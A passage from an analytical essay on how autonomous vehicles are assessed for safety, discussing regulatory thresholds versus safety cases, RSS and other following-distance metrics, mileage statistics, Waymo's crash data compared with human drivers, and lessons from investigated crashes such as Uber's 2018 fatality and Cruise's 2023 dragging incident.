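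But passing these tests is weak evidence of overall safety. Mattas and colleagues point out that such requirements do not show how many accidents a vehicle will avoid compared with a human driver. A vehicle could pass every cut-in test and still drive into an overturned trailer. Manufacturers can also tune a vehicle to the listed tests, so regulators have discussed letting authorities test any situation they choose. A badly chosen threshold can also do harm, because every design must meet it. The risk is greatest when a regulator prescribes how the vehicle must drive, because manufacturers then cannot use a better method if they find one.

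A safety case can cover the overturned trailer, along with sensor faults, remote operators and software updates, and it can change as the technology does. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts this approach with a single, bright-line performance metric. However, the result depends on who writes the argument and who reviews it. The draft guidance would let a manufacturer use either of Regulation 157's driver models as its careful driver if it explained the choice, but the first model sets an easier test than the second. Reviewers would also have to rely largely on engineering judgement to assess claims such as the independence of sensor failures.

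Under the EU regulation, the authority checks the manufacturer's safety argument through targeted spot checks and tests, so it sees only part of the evidence. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the vehicle's lifetime. Track tests cannot make up for a weak safety argument, because an authority cannot run enough of them to reveal rare failures.

The two approaches work better together, and the EU regulation already combines them. It requires an assessment of the safety concept, an audit of the manufacturer and reports from vehicles in service, but it also includes the thresholds. A manufacturer can argue for different values, but must justify departing from a published number. Regulation 185 omits most such numbers, with good reason, since countries with different roads and legal systems would have struggled to agree on one table, and the existing reference drivers are not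 good enough to fix in a global rule.

Numerical thresholds may return later, since GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments to both sets of rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its own approval system shortly, so the EU has to decide sooner whether to keep its cut-in and pedestrian thresholds. If it dropped them, European authorities would lose the part of the assessment that is easiest to repeat without the manufacturer's help.

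## What testing and road experience show

It takes separate evidence to establish whether a vehicle obeys its specification, whether obeying it prevents crashes, and whether the fleet crashes less than human drivers do. A fleet can often break its distance rule and still have very few crashes, because a short gap seldom leads to one. A vehicle can also keep the required distance from everything it detects and still hit something its sensors missed.

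Researchers have mostly tested whether autonomous vehicles obey their rules in simulation, where they can measure every gap. Baidu's Apollo broke more than half of the traffic laws in one such test. In other experiments, filters that looked far enough ahead kept simulated cars within their rules. These filter experiments also provide the most direct evidence that a margin prevents crashes. The same simulated traffic had far fewer collisions with a filter than without one, although simulated drivers do only what the simulator's equations allow.

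### RSS and the crashes that people have

NHTSA sorted American crashes into 37 types by what happened just before impact, such as "lead vehicle decelerating" or "running a red light". The types cover about 99.4 per cent of the light-vehicle crashes in a 2004 database. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* examines, for each type, when the situation became dangerous, who failed to respond properly, and whether a person would blame the same party.

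Most of the findings about blame are unsurprising. The rear car is to blame in all four types of rear-end crash. After an unsafe cut-in, the driver who cut in is to blame, but the other car should still brake moderately to restore the gap.

Blame is harder to assign at junctions. Suppose a driver runs a red light, and a car with a green light has enough room to stop but doesn't. Under RSS, only the car with the green light is to blame, although most people would also blame the driver who ran the light. Mobileye acknowledges this difference but defends it as cautious, because whenever people would blame the automated car, RSS does too. That is reasonable for designing a car, but a court would need a different rule for dividing the blame.

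Mobileye's test for blame is strict when a car hits a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. The car avoids blame only if it does not accelerate during its response time, then brakes until the impact, and has a lower average speed than the pedestrian from the moment the person becomes visible until the impact. For example, a child might run out at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. If the car has a response time of 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², its average speed stays at or above 5.1 m/s until it stops, so it is at fault in any collision that happens while it is moving. Mobileye does not require cars to drive slowly enough to avoid every such collision, which by its own calculation would mean passing parked cars at less than 1 m/s.

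The exercise shows that RSS addresses the common types of collision between two road users. It doesn't show how many of those crashes a car following RSS would avoid, because Mobileye ran no simulations and set no parameter values. The exercise also left out crashes with only one party, such as loss of control or hitting a stationary object. The list describes how people crash, and an automated car may crash in ways that hardly appear in a database from 2004.

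### Metrics that disagree about the same drive

A distance rule that measures danger well should agree with other measures of danger and with actual collisions. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 published metrics for one car following another, in 51 versions with different parameters. The metrics included time to collision, RSS, the fuzzy safety model and the UN Regulation 157 formula. The comparison used two sets of recordings, one of ordinary traffic on German motorways and one of standard driver-assistance tests that included collisions and near misses.

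The metrics have different units, so the team converted each result into a verdict, such as safe or unsafe, and counted how often two metrics gave the same one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Agreement was higher, at 0.92, for plain safe-or-unsafe verdicts on the test recordings, though metrics would often agree anyway if most moments are safe by any measure. Some of the disagreement is artificial, because the Regulation 157 metric counted every moment above 60 km/h with a car ahead as unsafe. It did so because the original regulation did not allow the system to operate above that speed.

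The study's three versions of RSS show how much the parameters matter. Huang and colleagues had derived two of the three parameter sets from recorded driving, using two fitting methods. The last column applies the standard RSS formula to two cars at 25 m/s.

| Version | Response time | Own braking | Front-car braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, method 1 | 1.924 s | 4.585 m/s² | 4.585 m/s² | 101 m |
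| Fitted, method 2 | 0.117 s | 7.986 m/s² | 8.086 m/s² | 5 m |
| Third set | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 40 m |

Saying that a car "complies with RSS" therefore means almost nothing without the parameter values. At this speed, a car 20 m behind another easily complies with one fitted version of RSS but is 81 m too close under the other.

The test recordings also allow a rough comparison with collisions. The table shows, for five cars, the share of moments that each metric counted as unsafe. Two other cars had too little data.

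| | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| RSS, third set | 5.7% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 16.4% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 6.0% | 14.2% | 30.2% | 7.5% | 28.6% |
| UN Regulation 157 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Time to collision below 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% |

All four metrics flag Cars 5 and 7, which had by far the highest collision rates, but they differ on which is worse. Car 6 also had collisions, yet under RSS it spent less time in unsafe situations than Cars 1 and 4, which had none. A statistical metric in the same study, which estimates the risk of leaving a set of safe states, ranked Car 6 as the most dangerous of the five. Time spent too close is evidently related to crashing, though five cars are far too few to measure the relation. It also doesn't capture how a car responds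 once it is too close, which RSS was designed to regulate.

### What a clean record proves

Counting crashes avoids the choice of metric but needs a great deal of driving. Suppose a system causes a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, independently of other hours. The probability that it drives m hours without one is

(1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm).

If a vehicle has probability p of a fatal accident in each hour of driving, one fatal accident is expected on average every 1/p hours, and the probability of driving that long without one is about e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a looser lower bound of e⁻², or 14 per cent, for any p below 0.1. Either figure is high enough to support their conclusion that a validation procedure with only 1/p hours of data will often fail to distinguish a dangerous system from a perfect one.

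One estimate of the human rate is one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The table shows how often an autonomous system with the same rate would have no fatal accidents during testing.

| Hours driven | Miles at 30 mph | Chance of no fatal accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 million | 37% |
| 2 million | 60 million | 14% |
| 3 million | 90 million | 5% |
| 4.6 million | 138 million | 1% |

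To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is as safe as human drivers, a developer needs 90 million miles without a fatal accident. One fatal accident raises this to about 142 million miles. Showing that the system is a thousand times safer would take 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

The calculation assumes that all hours are alike, but a developer can collect easy miles on empty roads, and the software changes during testing. Counting disengagements, when a human supervisor takes over, gives more events to analyse, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in rare, difficult cases.

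They also doubt that simulation can supply the missing miles. Suppose engineers show that a simulator correctly predicts the crash rate of one version of the planning software, then install a new version that very occasionally confuses human drivers by doing something odd. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old version never caused it, so its accuracy with the old version is not evidence that it can predict the new crashes.

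### Breaking the risk into parts

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, suggests testing for something more common than deaths. As Putze and colleagues explain, an example in the standard starts from an acceptable rate of harm and divides it by the chances that lead from a hazardous behaviour to that harm:

acceptable rate of the behaviour = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (P(dangerous situation) × P(nobody averts it) × P(serious injury))

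Suppose the acceptable rate is one serious injury per 10 million hours, and the hazardous behaviour is following too closely. Suppose also that the car in front brakes hard in 1 per cent of such episodes, that the cars collide in 10 per cent of those cases, and that 10 per cent of the collisions cause a serious injury. One episode in 10,000 then ends in serious injury, so the autonomous vehicle can follow too closely once per 1,000 hours and still meet the acceptable rate. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 hours without an episode, instead of 30 million hours without a serious injury.

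A formal margin is most useful in testing here, because it defines "too closely" exactly and so lets engineers count each occurrence. But the saving comes from the three probabilities, and Putze and colleagues object to how the standard's example treats them. The example considers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can cause the same injury and their combined risk has to stay within the acceptable total. It also takes the probabilities from field data as if they did not depend on the vehicle. A vehicle that drives more on motorways, for instance, meets more trucks and is therefore more likely to have one ahead. Putze and colleagues propose adding up the risk over every known combination of trigger, behaviour and dangerous event, with a justification for each probability, though this still leaves out combinations that nobody has thought of.

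Developers use scenario databases to look for those combinations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to draw test scenarios from accident records, expert knowledge and everyday driving. Recordings of everyday driving show how often each scenario occurs, and simulations estimate how often the system crashes in it and how severe those crashes are. Multiplying these three figures for each scenario and adding the results across the ODD gives an estimate of total risk. For example, if a close cut-in occurs once per 100 hours, the system crashes in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, and 5 per cent of those crashes cause serious injury, then cut-ins contribute one serious injury per 20 million hours.

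The total covers only the listed scenarios, and Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite. European projects are therefore linking national databases and developing measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers an ODD. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty on a much smaller scale. It describes a warehouse vehicle's surroundings with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is present, which gives 16 situations. Even with so few, the final model omitted those that did not occur during testing. Twenty such questions about a city street would give more than a million situations.

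Scenario tests are useful mainly because they make rare dangers occur often enough to study. They do not replace evidence from the road, where dangers occur at their actual rates.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo, which has by far the best-documented driverless fleet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and weights the human figures toward the districts where its cars drive most.

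| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The most serious category still contains few events. The published percentages imply about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. Chance cannot explain the difference, although a flaw in the benchmark could explain part of it.

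The strongest independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Even counting doubtful cases, they judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes would have been reported.

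Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same urban areas, excluding interstates and freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75 per cent. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

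The two analyses find similar reductions in injury crashes (82 and 81 per cent), but the underlying rates differ widely. In San Francisco, the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles according to Waymo and 1.27 according to Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's figure includes the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported, but without them it is still 4.56. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where it operates, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Neither choice is wrong, but it heavily affects the estimated benefit in a given city.

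Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than among human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference. The study is not fully independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

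Several criticisms remain:

- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it, which leaves fewer people to injure. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' did, and unknown injuries count as injuries, the reduction in the IIHS data falls from 75 to 66 per cent.
- **Different roads.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Quartz (2026) reports the related objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.
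- **A low bar.** The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A fleet can beat that average and still drive worse than a careful person.
- **Changing software.** About a third of Waymo's miles date from the first half of 2026, and the total pools many versions of the software.

None of these is large enough to reverse the result, and *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes the IIHS president as calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The IIHS data are too limited to show whether driverless cars also have fewer fatal crashes. They contain no fatal crash of a driverless car, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 in the same distance. By the mileage argument, a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a 33 per cent chance of recording none.

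The result also applies only to Waymo. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 comparable driverless crashes before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate without its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the government. The mix cannot show whether a fleet is safe, because rear-end crashes become a larger share of the total if other crashes become rarer.

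### Why crash rates do not isolate the margin

Waymo's crash pattern is roughly what a good following rule would produce. In the IIHS data, its cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91 per cent lower than for human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of its cars 13 times, a rate 40 per cent lower than for human drivers, with an interval from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. There is therefore no sign that cautious braking causes extra rear-end crashes overall.

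A distance rule is only one possible explanation for Waymo's safety record. Waymo's cars also have sensors that cover every direction at once, have no human driver who might be drunk or texting, and avoid some roads and weather. A fleet with the same sensors and no human drivers, but no formal margin, might do nearly as well. To find out, a developer would have to run the same cars on the same streets with and without the rule, which would be hard to justify if the developer believed the rule prevents injuries.

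Such a trial would also require roughly 570 million miles of driving in each half of the fleet. That distance would give the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the 5 per cent significance level, a doubling of Waymo's rate of running into the car ahead, which is 0.04 per million miles. Near misses are more common, but using them requires a metric of danger, and different metrics give conflicting results.

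### What went wrong in investigated crashes

Investigating a single crash cannot show how often crashes happen, but it can show which part of a safety argument failed. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 100 m away, and braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in about 40 m.

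Before the crash, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would continue into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The human supervisor was looking at a phone and did not intervene in time.

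Misprediction alone can cause a collision. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The software had detected the pickup but predicted the wrong path for it, and Waymo recalled the software. A reachable set based on the pickup's measured motion, rather than the direction it faced, might have covered its real path. Waymo issued another recall in 2025 because its cars had failed to avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. Assumptions about other drivers are irrelevant in those cases because the obstacles do not move.

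The Cruise crash of October 2023 showed that a complete specification needs separate rules for what a car does after a collision. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car then misjudged the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 6 m. A property such as "the gap is never zero" is already violated at the moment of contact and doesn't limit what the car does next. The rules for after a crash should begin with a ban on moving while someone may be under the car.

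Waymo's December 2025 recall involved cars that drove past school buses stopped with their warning lights on. A car can do this while keeping ample clearance from the bus and every visible child, so a distance rule would not prevent it. The law requires drivers to stop because children may be about to appear.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Teoh and colleagues report that the child had minor injuries and that the NTSB opened an investigation. Any safety argument that assumed nobody would run out would have failed here. Under Mobileye's test, blame would depend on whether the car's average speed, from the moment the child became visible, was lower than the child's. Investigators, but not the public, can calculate this from the car's recordings.

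### What developers disclose

Waymo publishes its miles by city, a list of the crashes it counted, and the data behind its comparisons, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. Other companies release little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues read crash descriptions and found that companies had redacted nearly all of them, some completely. The researchers call for monthly mileage reports for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

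Better crash data would still not show whether a vehicle obeys its specification. Mobileye has published the RSS formulas in full, and Intel's open-source software includes suggested parameters, but Mobileye leaves the final values to industry and regulators. Waymo's safety data describe outcomes, and the company uses its own safety case to judge whether its software is ready for release. To check a deployed car against its distance rule, an outsider would need the response time and braking rates the car assumes, the gaps it measured, and a record of how often it got closer than the required distance or its onboard checks rejected a plan.
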